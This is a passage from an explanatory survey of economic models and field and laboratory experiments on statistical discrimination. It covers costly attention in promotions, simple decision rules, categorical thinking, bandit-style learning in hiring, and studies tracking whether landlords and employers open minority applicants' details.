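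Wendy usually gets the promotion when she is the more productive worker. But they are equally productive more than half of the time, and then Michael gets it in about three cases out of four. The employer saves attention by not checking carefully whether Michael is more productive than Wendy or equally productive. The promoted worker is still productive 90% of the time, only slightly less often than the 92% if information were free. The mutual information of this evaluation is about 0.19, which gives an information cost of roughly 0.058.

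These probabilities also determine what each worker gains from effort. High effort raises a worker's chance of being productive from 0.6 to 0.8.

Wendy's benefit from effort depends on whether Michael is productive. When he is, which happens 80% of the time, being productive herself raises her chance of promotion only from 0.02 to 0.26. When he is not, it raises her chance from 0.26 to 0.91. Being productive therefore raises her chance by an average of 0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.65, or about 0.32. Effort raises it by a fifth of that, or about 0.06.

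Wendy is productive 60% of the time. When she is, being productive raises Michael's chance from 0.09 to 0.74. When she isn't, it raises his chance from 0.74 to 0.98. His average gain from being productive is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.49, and effort again gives him a fifth of that.

With unrounded probabilities, effort adds 0.098 to Michael's chance of promotion and 0.065 to Wendy's. (Echenique and Li print 0.081 for Wendy, apparently by mistake, since their formula and probabilities give 0.065.) If effort costs 0.07, Michael works and Wendy doesn't. The employer expected this, so it has no reason to change how it evaluates them.

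An employer who expected both to work would have no reason to favor either when they were equally productive. Effort would then add 0.093 to each worker's chance, which exceeds the effort cost of 0.07, so both would work. The same two people can therefore end up in an equal equilibrium or an unequal one. Discrimination here hurts the employer as well as Wendy, since profit after the cost of attention is about 0.90 in the equal equilibrium and 0.85 in the unequal one.

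### When the employer prefers discrimination

The ranking can change when attention costs more. Suppose that effort raises the chance of being productive from 0.7 to 0.8 and costs 0.04. Echenique and Li's formulas then give these results:

| Attention cost λ | Equal equilibrium | Unequal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | Both work | None |
| 0.26 to 0.46 | Both work | Exists, but the employer earns less |
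| 0.46 to 0.50 | Neither works | Exists, and the employer earns more |
| Above 0.50 | Neither works | None |

The unequal equilibrium exists only when the cost of attention is intermediate. If the cost is very low, even a worker whom the employer expects to slack can win the promotion often enough to make effort worthwhile, so Wendy works. If it is very high, the evaluation is too imprecise to make even Michael's effort worthwhile.

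At λ = 0.48, the employer can't get both workers to work by treating them equally, because the evaluation would be too noisy to make effort worthwhile. Neither would work, and the employer would be choosing between two equally unpromising workers, for a profit of about 0.79. In the unequal equilibrium, Michael still works, the employer has a safe default choice, and the profit is about 0.84. Echenique and Li point out that in Arrow's theory everyone is typically worse off in the discriminatory outcome. Here, the employer and Michael would both choose to keep the unequal equilibrium.

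The unequal equilibrium is confined to intermediate attention costs only if the chances of being productive with high and low effort add up to more than 1, and the cost of effort is low enough that Wendy would work if information were free. The employer prefers the unequal equilibrium only if even a low-effort worker is productive more than half of the time, and the cost of effort isn't too low. In the example above, the cost of effort has to lie between about 0.033 and 0.042. In the earlier case, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, no cost of effort satisfies all the conditions. So an employer can profit from discrimination in this model, but only for a fairly small range of parameter values.

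The result also requires that the workers compete for a single promotion. If the employer judged each worker separately, as in Coate and Loury's model, favoring Michael would not reduce the attention needed to judge Wendy, and the employer would generally have no reason to treat two identical workers differently.

The assumption about how attention costs depend on beliefs is more questionable. Under mutual information, an evaluation costs less when the employer is already fairly sure of the answer, so having a default favorite reduces attention costs. When Echenique and Li instead used a cost that treats the two workers alike and doesn't change with the employer's beliefs about who works harder, the unequal equilibrium disappeared. With a fixed cost for learning one worker's productivity exactly, like the all-or-nothing inspection in the résumé example, unequal equilibria can survive, but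 the employer always does best in an equal one. The result that employers can prefer discrimination therefore depends on the kind of cost, and it is not obvious which kind is closest to that of a manager writing annual reviews.

Echenique and Li extend the model to two tasks. At intermediate attention costs, an employer may assume that men have trained for one task and women for the other, and evaluate them accordingly. Each group then trains for the task in which it expects a favorable evaluation, which makes the stereotype accurate. This can happen only if the tasks have similar training costs and pay, because otherwise both groups would train for the better one.

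### Cheaper attention and equal promotion

Many organizations try to reduce bias by telling managers to slow down and follow a set procedure before they judge anyone. Echenique and Li treat this as a cut in the cost of attention. In the example with an effort cost of 0.04, lowering the attention cost from 0.6 to 0.48 makes the unequal equilibrium possible, and lowering it further to 0.2 removes it. As the attention cost falls from 0.50 to 0.26, the unequal equilibrium hardly changes, and Michael's overall chance of promotion drops only from about 67% to 64%.

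They suggest that this could explain why evaluations of such training have had mixed results, but managers ignoring the training could also explain them. The mixed results are weak evidence for the model because it allows easier attention to raise, lower or barely change discrimination, which makes it compatible with almost any set of results. Testing the model would require measuring how attentive managers are before and after the training.

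A quota has a clearer effect. If the employer must give Michael and Wendy the same overall chance of promotion, the unequal equilibrium, in which he works and she doesn't, disappears. If Michael worked and Wendy didn't, the employer could meet the quota only by favoring Wendy when they were equally productive. Michael would then gain less from being productive when Wendy was, which had provided most of his reward for effort, and Wendy would gain more from being productive when Michael was. Her reward for effort would be larger than his, so he wouldn't work while she didn't. This result requires only that the two chances of being productive add up to more than 1. Unlike in Coate and Loury's model, the quota creates no new equilibrium in which the favored worker tries less.

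However, equal chances of promotion don't guarantee that anyone works. At an attention cost of 0.4 in the same example, a quota moves the workers from the unequal equilibrium to one in which both work, and the employer gains. At 0.48, it moves them to one in which neither works, which raises Wendy's chance of promotion from 33% to 50% but leaves Michael and the employer worse off.

The model gives employers a further reason to resist open rules. Echenique and Li find that discrimination would be easier to sustain if the employer could announce an evaluation method in advance and stick to it, because the employer could then commit to a biased method that motivates the workers. A ban on explicit discrimination might prevent that, but it wouldn't apply to the unequal equilibrium described above, in which the employer announces nothing and the bias lies in how closely a manager looks at each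 worker.

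## Models of simple rules and limited learning

The employer in Echenique and Li's model adapts the evaluation to each pair of workers. Many organizations instead apply one fixed, simple rule to everybody. A college may stop reading essays, for example, or a bank may score loans on five facts instead of fifty. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that such a rule can hurt a disadvantaged group even though it ignores the same things about everyone. They also prove that it can give an unprejudiced decision-maker a new reason to discriminate.

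### Merging people into cells

Their model starts with a full prediction function, f, which gives an applicant's true quality from a list of features. Group membership adds nothing to it, so two applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they belong to. The groups differ only in how often their members have the favorable features. Group A is advantaged and group D disadvantaged, in the sense that A's members are more heavily represented at every step up in quality. Formally, if f(x) > f(x′) for two sets of features x and x′, then

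μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D),

where μ is the share of all applicants who have those features and belong to that group.

A simplification sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average quality as a score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the result simple if each cell fixes some features and leaves the others open. For example, one cell might contain everyone who has a degree and lives locally. Scoring people on a short list of features produces cells of this kind, and so does a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. At least one cell has to mix people of different quality, since otherwise the simplification loses no information about quality.

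The decision-maker accepts applicants from the highest score down until the places run out. Efficiency is the average quality of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

For example, suppose 100 applicants from each group look identical on paper. Success depends on a skill that is costly to check, and 60 of the A applicants and 30 of the D applicants have it. If the firm checks everyone, a skilled person scores 1 and an unskilled person scores 0, and knowing the group doesn't improve the prediction. If it checks nobody, all 200 people fall into one cell and score 0.45. The group label is now informative, because A applicants average 0.6 and D applicants 0.3. A firm that requires a score of 0.5 and knows each applicant's group will accept all of group A, including the 40 without the skill, and reject all of group D, including the 30 with it.

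The table shows the average outcome if the firm instead has exactly 100 places to fill and draws lots among people with equal scores.

| Rule | Skilled people accepted | People accepted from D |
|---|---|---|
| Check nobody, ignore group | 45 | 50 |
| Check nobody, prefer A | 60 | 0 |
| Check D only, accept its skilled members, then draw lots among everyone else | 55 | 59 |
| Check D only, accept its skilled members, then prefer A | 72 | 30 |
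| Check everyone | 90 | 36 |

### What simplification costs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's first theorem is that for every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both efficiency and equity for any number of places, and strictly better on both for some number of places. In the table, the third rule improves on the first in this way, and the fourth improves on the second.

The proof relies on the fact that a simple rule groups some applicants with others who are better or worse than they are. If a simple cell contains both groups, its best members include some D applicants and its worst include some A applicants. Moving a few of the best D applicants into their own cell raises their ranking. This increases efficiency because they are better than those left in the original cell, and increases equity because they belong to D. Moving some of the worst A applicants down the ranking has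 the same effect.

The harder case is a rule that already separates the groups, like the second one in the table. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must give some A applicant a higher score than a D applicant with the same features. In this example, a skilled A applicant scores 0.6 and a skilled D applicant scores 0.3. Correcting that difference again improves both measures.

Their second theorem concerns rules that ignore group and merge people of different quality. Splitting the cells of such a rule by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity. In the table, this is the step from the first rule to the second, which gains 15 skilled people and loses everyone from group D. This happens because members of group A are more likely to have the good features the rule left out, so their average quality is higher in any mixed cell. The same problem arises when a college stops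 reading essays, if students from poorly funded schools write strong ones less often. Students from those schools who do write well can no longer show it, and their background now counts against them.

A group label can even predict suitability better than a real qualification does. In another of their examples, a suitable applicant needs at least two of three qualifications. Each member of group A has a 90% chance of having each qualification, independently of the others, and each member of group D has a 10% chance. The firm can look at only one fact about each person. If it accepts everyone with the first qualification, 91% of the people it accepts are suitable. If it accepts everyone in group A, 97% of them are suitable.

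The most detailed rule isn't necessarily the most equitable. Checking everyone brings in 36 people from D, whereas the lottery brings in 50. The rules that beat the lottery on both measures may look odd. The one in the table checks only group D, and some rules in the proof have to treat identical applicants differently at random. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow rules to use group membership partly because the groups might be, say, poor and rich districts, which colleges already take into account.

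*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proposes gathering more data to help identify qualified people in groups with lower averages, which is similar to the third rule. It also finds that even when the data leaves out group membership, able applicants from those groups are often more likely to be rejected than equally able applicants from other groups.

A bigger limitation is that the first theorem doesn't count the cost of the better rule. Firms simplify because information is expensive, and checking 100 people from group D may cost more than ten extra skilled workers are worth. The theorem shows that simplicity reduces equity as well as accuracy, which matters to anyone who wants interpretable models because they are easier to audit, but it doesn't show that these losses outweigh the benefits.

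The condition on the groups is also strong. A lower average for D isn't sufficient, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan show with a counterexample. In it, group D averages 0.174 and group A 0.182, and a rule looks at only one of two relevant features. Among people with that feature, D averages 0.825 and A 0.72. Among people without it, D averages 0.050 and A 0.047. A has the higher overall average only because a larger share of its members have the feature. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Telling the decision-maker each applicant's group would therefore help D. It is also an open question whether the theorems extend to rules that add up weighted points, as many real scoring systems do.

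### When ignoring group predicts better

Csaszar, Jue-Rajasingh and Jensen (2023) argue in *When Less Is More* that using group membership often makes predictions worse, whereas the second theorem implies that it improves the predictions of a decision-maker with limited information. In their model, even small inconsistencies in judgment can make someone who uses group membership less accurate than someone who ignores it.

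*Discrimination Isn't Just Unethical — It's Inefficient*, a summary from Rice University's business school, describes a model that distinguishes a cause of good performance that employers can't see, such as programming ability, from a visible trait that is only correlated with it, such as sex. People weigh the visible trait inconsistently because their mood changes or the information is ambiguous. This inconsistency matters more in the model than either an uncertain environment or biased views of what counts as productive.

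Both results can be true, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's decision-maker knows the exact average of every cell and applies it the same way each time. A rough calculation, simpler than the model of Csaszar and colleagues, shows how much inconsistency it takes to reverse the conclusion. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by g in average quality. The right adjustment adds g/2 to one group's scores and subtracts g/2 from the other's. Ignoring group adds (g/2)² to the average squared error of the predictions. If an evaluator's adjustment is right on average but varies from one applicant to the next with a standard deviation of s, it adds s² instead. Using group therefore helps only if s is less than g/2.

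Small inconsistencies in how an evaluator adjusts for group membership can cancel the benefit of adjusting when the groups differ only slightly, but not when they differ a lot. In the skill example the gap is 0.3, so the evaluator would have to be very erratic, with an adjustment that varied by more than 0.15, before ignoring group membership was better. If the gap were 0.04, a variation of just over 0.02 would be enough.

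Even a perfectly consistent evaluator has to estimate the gap between groups from data. If the true success rates are 47% and 43%, a firm needs records of about 310 people from each group before adjusting by its own estimate works better, on average, than making no adjustment. Rice Business points out that AI would remove human inconsistency and so could make statistical discrimination easier to justify, although the data AI relies on are often biased. AI would still have the same estimation problem wherever data on a group are scarce.

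### Why small groups get one category

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorems apply to whatever cells a simple rule uses. Fryer and Jackson (2008), in *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, ask which cells a person with limited memory would choose. In their model, an employer sorts past workers into a fixed number of categories, matches each new worker to a category, and expects that worker to match the category's average. The best sorting minimizes the total distance between each person and their category's average.

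In the main example, the employer has met 45 skilled and 45 unskilled white workers, and five skilled and five unskilled black workers. The employer has only three categories for these four types, so at least two types must share one. If all the black workers share a category, each of the ten is 0.5 from the category's average on skill, for a total distance of 5. If the unskilled workers of both races share a category instead, each white worker is 0.1 from the average on race and each black worker is 0.9 from it, for a total of 9. Merging all the white workers would give 45. The best sorting, which has the smallest total distance, separates skilled from unskilled white workers but puts all the black workers together.

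The employer then expects 1 from a skilled white worker and 0.5 from any black worker. If a job requires more than 0.5, every skilled white worker qualifies and no black worker does, even though the two groups are equally skilled on average and the employer could see each person's skill. Here the smaller group is worse off because it is smaller, whereas in Coate and Loury's model either group could end up in the worse equilibrium.

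This depends on the employer having a reason to keep track of race. Fryer and Jackson suppose that people use the same categories at work and in social life, where race or culture may help them predict how an encounter will go. In the example, it is better to sort by skill first when predicting skill accurately matters more than 1.8 times as much as predicting race accurately. Skill could easily matter that much to someone who hires for a living, and a fourth category would also solve the problem.

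The effect of group size is hard to predict. A group can be too small to be worth tracking. In another of Fryer and Jackson's examples, an advertiser who divides 1,010 consumers into three segments does best to ignore race, because only ten of the consumers belong to the minority. Meeting more people from a group can also make predictions about it worse. As a type of person becomes more common, the best sorting may move it from a category shared with one similar type to a category shared with two less similar types.

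As evidence, they cite a name-swap test by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which the racial gap in callbacks was larger among better-qualified applicants. This result is consistent with employers not distinguishing between skilled and unskilled black applicants. But it would also fit Phelps's model if employers found black applicants' résumés less reliable, so it isn't strong evidence for categories in particular.

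### Learning only about the people one chooses

The decision-makers in the models so far either know the averages they use or can look them up in their records. In practice, they have to learn these averages, and they usually see results only for the people they accept. A firm finds out how its hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A player chooses repeatedly between machines with unknown payouts and sees only what the chosen machine pays. Each turn involves an explore-exploit trade-off between trying a machine to learn about it and playing the one that looks best so far. A player who explores too little may settle on a worse machine, and one who explores too much wastes money on machines already known to be bad.

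Suppose 1,000 employers each hire two people from a group in which 80% of workers do well. By chance, about 40 will see both hires fail. If they stop hiring from the group, they will go on believing that its members are poor workers. About 640 employers will see both hires succeed and may think too highly of the group, but they will keep hiring from it and soon correct the mistake. Because only the overestimates get corrected, employers as a whole end up with too low an opinion of the group. Denrell and March called this the hot-stove effect.

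False beliefs can also start with good luck. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai et al., 2022) simulates people who repeatedly choose someone to ask for help from one of four groups. Members of every group help 90% of the time. The simulated people use Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. They keep a range of plausible helping rates for each group, draw one value at random from each range, and ask someone from the group with the highest value.

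The simulated people begin with an estimate of 50% for every group. If the first person they ask helps, their estimate for that group rises to 67%, and a second success raises it to 75%. The estimates for the other three groups stay at 50%, so the simulated people become less and less likely to try them. After 40 rounds, they usually had a fairly accurate estimate for one group and underestimated the rest. This mistake harms only the neglected groups, since the simulated people would not have received help more often from any other group.

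Bai et al. then tested the idea on people. In the first experiment, participants visited a fictional city and chose business partners from four invented groups over 40 rounds, earning a cent each time a partner helped. Again, every group helped 90% of the time. Participants who chose their own partners picked their favorite group 22 times on average and their least favorite five times. Asked afterward how often out of 100 each group would help, they gave average estimates from 86 for the favorite down to 42 for the least favorite. Participants whose partners the program assigned at random, ten from each group, gave estimates from 93 down to 76. (Some spread appears even here because the averages are taken after ranking each participant's groups.)

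The second experiment, with 2,005 participants, tested whether the cause was the act of choosing or the lopsided experience that resulted from it. Some participants only watched another participant's sequence of chosen partners and rewards. Their estimates differed between groups at least as much as those of the people who chose, so the lopsided experience was enough to produce the difference.

The effect was smaller in this larger experiment. The typical spread between a participant's four estimates was 4 points greater for people who chose their partners than for people with random partners, compared with 11 points in the first experiment. The setting also made the effect more likely, because nearly everyone was helpful and participants had little reason to try other groups. When Bai et al. gave the groups different rates of helping, from 10% to 90%, participants mostly found the best group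 and judged the groups more accurately.

### Hiring as a bandit problem

In hiring, the best candidate is sometimes from one group and sometimes from another, so neglecting a group costs the firm too. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a long series of firms that each hire one person. The process is as follows:

1. Several majority candidates and at least one minority candidate apply. The firm sees each one's characteristics, such as grades and references.
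2. The firm predicts each candidate's skill from the records of everyone whom earlier firms hired, using a separate regression for each group.
3. It hires the candidate with the highest prediction.
4. The new worker's true skill becomes known and joins the shared records.

The groups are identical, but the firms don't know this. They are unprejudiced and use the data correctly, but each cares only about its own hire. Komiyama and Noda measure the harm by regret, the total skill that firms lose by not hiring the candidates they would have chosen if they had known how everyone's characteristics predict skill.

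If each vacancy attracts one candidate from each group, the market corrects itself. Even when firms underrate the minority, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the minority candidate gets the job, and the new record improves the next prediction. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so a hundred times as many hires produce only about ten times the loss, and the loss per hire shrinks toward zero. But correction can be slow if candidates are much alike, because the majority candidate is then rarely weak enough to lose the job.

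If majority candidates outnumber minority ones by enough, a minority that starts with a few bad records may never get another hire, because there is nearly always a good majority candidate. With one minority candidate per vacancy, about ten majority candidates are enough to create this problem over 1,000 hires, and about twenty over a million. Komiyama and Noda call the problem perpetual underestimation. They prove that its probability falls very slowly, if at all, as the number of hires grows, so the expected loss per hire hardly shrinks.

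These firms read every application, unlike the recruiter who left one group's résumés unopened, but they lack experience with the people they turned down.

The result depends heavily on firms running a separate regression for each group. Since the groups are identical in the model, a firm that ignored group and pooled all the records could learn about minority candidates from majority hires, and the trap would disappear. This is another case in which a firm predicts better by using less information. Komiyama and Noda accept that identical groups are unrealistic, and they argue that firms need to read some characteristics differently across groups, such as recommendation letters, which follow different customs in different cultures. Pooling would then introduce its own errors, which a firm has to weigh against the shortage of data on the smaller group.

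One remedy is to pay firms to explore. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy based on the upper confidence bound, the highest skill a candidate could plausibly have given the data so far. The subsidy equals the difference between this bound and the firm's best guess of the candidate's skill, so it is large for groups that firms know little about and shrinks as records accumulate. Employers can build a similar bonus into résumé-screening software. If the government ends the subsidy once firms have enough data to keep learning through ordinary hiring, the total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

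The National Football League introduced the Rooney Rule to make teams interview at least one minority candidate for senior jobs. An interview gives an underrated candidate the chance to show something that isn't in the records. In the model, this breaks the trap, but it works well only if interviews reveal a lot. The rule also has a lasting drawback when there are many majority candidates, because the second-best of them is often better than the best minority candidate but loses the interview. In simulations of 1,000 hires, applying the rule to the first 100 and then dropping it led to fairer hiring and smaller losses.

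Komiyama and Noda are therefore more optimistic about temporary affirmative action than Coate and Loury. But workers in Komiyama and Noda's model have fixed skills, so a policy that makes jobs easier to get can't weaken anyone's reason to train. They note that underestimation would do more harm if workers could choose how much to train.

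## Experiments on people who judge others

Most field experiments on hiring record only the employer's answer, so they don't show whether the employer opened the application. Bartoš and colleagues measured this by sending employers emails that kept the applicant's details behind a link and recording who clicked on it.

### Experiments that record only the answer

In the best-known name-swap test, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring* reports that they sent about 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 ads between July 2001 and May 2002. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a National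 Bureau of Economic Research digest, reports about one callback per 10 résumés for white-sounding names and one per 15 for African-American-sounding names. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes, and there was little sign that employers were inferring social class from the names.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 job applications to 108 of the biggest US employers. They sent nearly 800 to each company, which let them compare companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 13% of companies have no gap or favor Black names, and about 16% have a gap of four points or more.

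An average can also hide discrimination altogether. Kline and colleagues found no significant overall gap between men and women, but the gap varied across companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* explains that some firms favored women and others favored men.

The design is simple enough that researchers now use it on language models too. But they can't tell from callbacks whether an employer is acting on dislike, guesswork or inattention. Suppose three employers each receive 1,500 applications with white names and 1,500 with Black names, and each calls back 150 people from the first group and 100 from the second. The first employer reads every résumé and dislikes Black applicants. The second also reads every résumé but believes, rightly or wrongly, that Black applicants will do worse in the job than white applicants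 with the same résumé. The third has no dislike and calls back one in ten of the people whose résumés it reads, but it opens only two-thirds of the résumés with Black names. Better evidence of skill on the résumé might persuade the second employer, but it wouldn't affect the third employer's decision when the résumé went unopened.

Varying the quality of the résumés is of limited help in distinguishing between explanations of discrimination. In the working-paper version of their study, Bertrand and Mullainathan report that a better résumé brought 30% more callbacks under a white name, and that the improvement was smaller under a Black name. Bartoš and colleagues point out that this would happen if employers stopped reading at the name, but Phelps's model and Fryer and Jackson's can also explain it.

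Birkelund (2016), in *Rational Laziness*, describes a similar puzzle from Norway, where two research projects found that employers treated applications from immigrants the same as those from immigrants' Norwegian-born children. If employers were using foreign names to guess at poor Norwegian or unfamiliar schooling, they should have preferred the children, whose applications showed a Norwegian education. When the researchers interviewed employers about the children's prospects, the employers kept returning to immigrants in general.

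Birkelund suspects that many employers automatically sort applicants into insiders and outsiders, especially in the first round, when they have many applications and little time. This saves effort, so it can be sensible even though nobody consciously chose it. But plain prejudice against foreign names would produce the same callbacks, and Birkelund doesn't claim to be able to tell the two apart.

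### Recording who opens the application

Bartoš and colleagues ran their first experiment in the Czech Republic, mostly in Prague, between December 2009 and August 2010. They answered 1,800 online ads for small apartments that landlords had placed without an agent. Each email came from one of three invented men. Jiří Hájek is an ordinary Czech name, Phan Quyet Nguyen sounds Vietnamese, and Gejza Horváth suggests a member of the Roma minority. (In a survey of 50 people, 82% took the last name for Roma, and everyone took the other two for Czech and Asian.)

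Some emails gave only the applicant's name and asked to see the apartment. Others added a link to his personal web page, where five closed boxes contained his education, job, age, marital status and smoking habits. Each landlord's link had its own hidden number, so the researchers knew who had clicked and which boxes they had opened. A further set of emails had no link but gave these facts in a sentence in the message.

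The second experiment used the same names to apply for 274 Czech jobs in sales, customer service and office administration between August and October 2012. Here the link led to a résumé, with buttons that revealed more about each part of it. The 2014 version of the paper gives these rates:

| | Majority name | Asian name | Roma name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartments: invited to a viewing on the name alone | 78% | 39% | 43% |
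| Apartments: landlord opened the web page | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| Jobs: invited to an interview | 14% | 5% | 8% |
| Jobs: employer opened the résumé | 63% | 47% | 66% |

(The introduction to the 2013 draft by Bartoš and colleagues gives the majority interview rate as 13%, but the text of both versions has 14%.)

Minority applicants did worse in both markets. Landlords invited 41% of applicants with either of the two minority names based on the name alone, about half the majority rate. Yet they sought more information about minority applicants. They opened 41% of the minority web pages and 33% of the majority ones, and looked at an average of 1.75 of the five facts about a minority applicant and 1.29 about a majority one. Employers, by contrast, opened résumés with the Asian name least often.

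The theory of costly attention predicts this pattern. In the apartment market, the rate was near half for the minority names, which suggests a close decision, and well above half for the majority name. In the job market, every rate was far below half and the Asian rate was the lowest, so employers had the least reason to read the résumé with the Asian name.

Landlords' interest in minority applicants seems to have been more than curiosity about people unlike themselves (93% of the landlords had majority names), because information about these applicants also changed the landlords' decisions. A sentence in the email describing a single non-smoker with a steady job and a high-school education raised the minority invitation rate by 8 percentage points, or by 15 points if it mentioned a college degree instead. The majority rate stayed at 78% with or without the sentence. Of the five boxes, the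 one about the applicant's job showed the clearest difference between the names, which also looks more like checking whether he could pay the rent than like curiosity.

Bartoš and colleagues treat apartments as a market in which most applicants get in, where extra scrutiny should hurt the minority. But fewer than half of landlords invited a minority applicant on his name alone, which suggests that the standard for an invitation lay between the two groups' averages. In their model, extra attention to the group with the lower average then narrows the gap. The gap did narrow, from 37 percentage points to 23, when the email included a link to the applicant's web page. With the link, landlords invited 72% of majority and 49% of minority applicants. However, the web page was flattering, so it would probably have helped any applicant landlords had doubts about.

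The evidence for the reversal is also less consistent than the combined figures suggest. Landlords opened the Roma applicant's page significantly more often than the majority applicant's, but employers opened his résumé about as often as the majority applicant's, whereas the model predicts a rate between those for the Asian and majority names. For the Asian name, the difference reverses as predicted, but the five-point difference among landlords could easily be due to chance. The job experiment was also small, with 274 applications leading to only about 25 interview invitations.

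### The German experiment

Bartoš and colleagues also ran a larger job experiment in Germany in August and September 2013. They answered 745 job ads under German or Turkish names. This time the résumé link led to a server error, so the researchers could see how hard employers would try to get the résumé.

| | German name | Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the link | 81% | 75% |
| Average number of attempts to open the résumé | 2.8 | 2.1 |
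| Wrote to ask for the résumé again | 31% | 19% |

The difference grew with the effort required. Clicking takes almost no effort, and the gap in clicks was about six percentage points and only marginally significant. Writing an email takes a minute or two, and employers were more than one and a half times as likely to do it for a German name. The model predicts that the gap widens as the required effort rises from a low level. Bartoš and colleagues also take the pattern as a hint that employers were choosing deliberately, because an automatic reaction should show up most in something as thoughtless as a click.

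Some of the emails mentioned that the applicant had been looking for work for 18 months. This cut the share of employers who clicked from 83% to 73%, and the share who asked for the résumé again from 27% to 18%. Employers thus read less about applicants with an unpromising first line even when that line was unrelated to ethnicity. The effect was similar for German and Turkish names.

The German experiment did not include landlords, so the published article by Bartoš and colleagues (2016) supports the job-market half of the reversal with evidence from two countries and the housing half with evidence from only one.

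### What the reversal rules out

An unconscious aversion to minority names and greater difficulty in judging minority applicants should each make people read less about those applicants in both markets, so neither can explain the landlords' behavior on its own. Becker's and Phelps's models explain the lower invitation rates but not why people read different amounts about different applicants.

In the 2013 draft, Bartoš and colleagues accept that some of the landlords and employers may have been prejudiced. A landlord who would rather not have Roma tenants may still take one with a good enough job, and would open the web page to check. A landlord who worries only about the rent would behave the same way.

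Apartments and jobs also differ in ways besides selectivity. Landlords often deal with their tenants in person, so they may have more at stake than a personnel manager who may never work with the people hired. Bartoš and colleagues reply that higher stakes should make a landlord read more about everyone, but shouldn't change which group gets more attention. Another explanation is harder to rule out: people may expect minority applicants' web pages to be unusually informative and their résumés unusually uninformative, although nobody has given a good reason why they should. Comparing lenient and selective employers within one market would be a cleaner test, but the Czech data didn't allow it because interview rates were far from half in every part of the job market.

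Most of the gap in interviews that Bartoš and colleagues could measure arose after the employer had opened the résumé or for reasons unrelated to opening it. In the 2013 draft, an Asian name lowered the chance of an interview by 8.1 percentage points. This fell to 6.6 points when they accounted for whether the employer had opened the résumé, and the change was not statistically significant. Among employers who opened the résumé, 19% invited the majority applicant and 9% invited the minority applicants. Clicks are a crude measure of attention, however, because some employers glance at a résumé while others study it, and in some firms an assistant prints everything for a manager who may not read it.

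### Misreading the evidence

People can also misinterpret what they read. Field experiments are poorly suited to showing this because an invented applicant has no true quality to compare with the employer's judgment. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, set up a laboratory task with a known correct answer.

In one experiment, 241 Americans recruited online played 75 rounds of a guessing game. In each round, the computer drew a fictitious person, each with a score, from a green or an orange group. Scores averaged 40 in the green group and 60 in the orange group, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. The participant learned the person's group, then saw a grid of 100 dots for a quarter of a second. The number of black dots was the person's score. The participant guessed the score and then saw the right answer. More accurate guesses gave a better chance of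 winning $20.

The setup largely removes the three explanations that are hard to separate in callback gaps. Participants had no history of disliking orange people. They had little reason to hold false beliefs about the averages, because a chart of both groups' scores stayed on the screen and they had to pass a quiz on it. A quarter of a second also gave them almost no chance to choose to look more closely.

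Participants still misread the dots. They saw about 2.2 too few when the person was green and about 2.2 too many when the person was orange. Esponda and colleagues call this representative signal distortion. High scores are more typical of the orange group than of the green one, so someone who has just read "orange" tends to see a higher score than is there. In their model, the size of the misreading is

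shift = d × (1 − b) × (group's average − other group's average),

where b is the weight that the evidence deserves in Phelps's formula and d measures how prone a person is to the error. Given how noisily the participants saw the dots, b was about 0.56. A shift of 2.2 with averages 20 points apart then implies a d of about 0.25. If the formula also holds outside the laboratory, the misreading should be worse when the evidence is noisier, as it would be for a recruiter who skims.

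The participants also gave their own impression of the dots too much weight, about 0.82 instead of 0.56, and so made too little use of the group average. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

When an orange person and a green person both score 50, participants on average see the orange person's dots as 52.2 and the green person's as 47.8. They then adjust each number a little toward that person's group average and guess 53.6 and 46.4. About half of the 7.1-point gap between the guesses comes from misreading the dots. The rest comes from using the group averages, as an ideal statistician also would.

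### Changing what people see first

Esponda and colleagues gave other participants different versions of the game. Some saw the dots three seconds before they learned the group. Others met only green people or only orange people and didn't know another group existed. The rest saw the chart but never learned which group a person came from. The table shows what the estimates for the last 38 rounds imply, along with two benchmarks for someone who saw the dots as noisily as the original participants did but made no mistakes.

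| | Gap between equal people, in points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Group shown before the dots | 7.1 | 59 |
| Dots shown before the group | 3.9 | 56 |
| Only one group throughout | 2.0 | 42 |
| Group never shown | 0.6 | 71 |
| Benchmark: best use of dots and group | 8.8 | 44 |
| Benchmark: best use of dots alone | 0 | 56 |

The original participants treated the two groups nearly as differently as the ideal statistician would, but made much larger errors. They could have been about as accurate if they had ignored the group and adjusted every impression toward the overall average of 50. *Discrimination Without Reason* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the accuracy that people gained from discriminating as "marginal at best".

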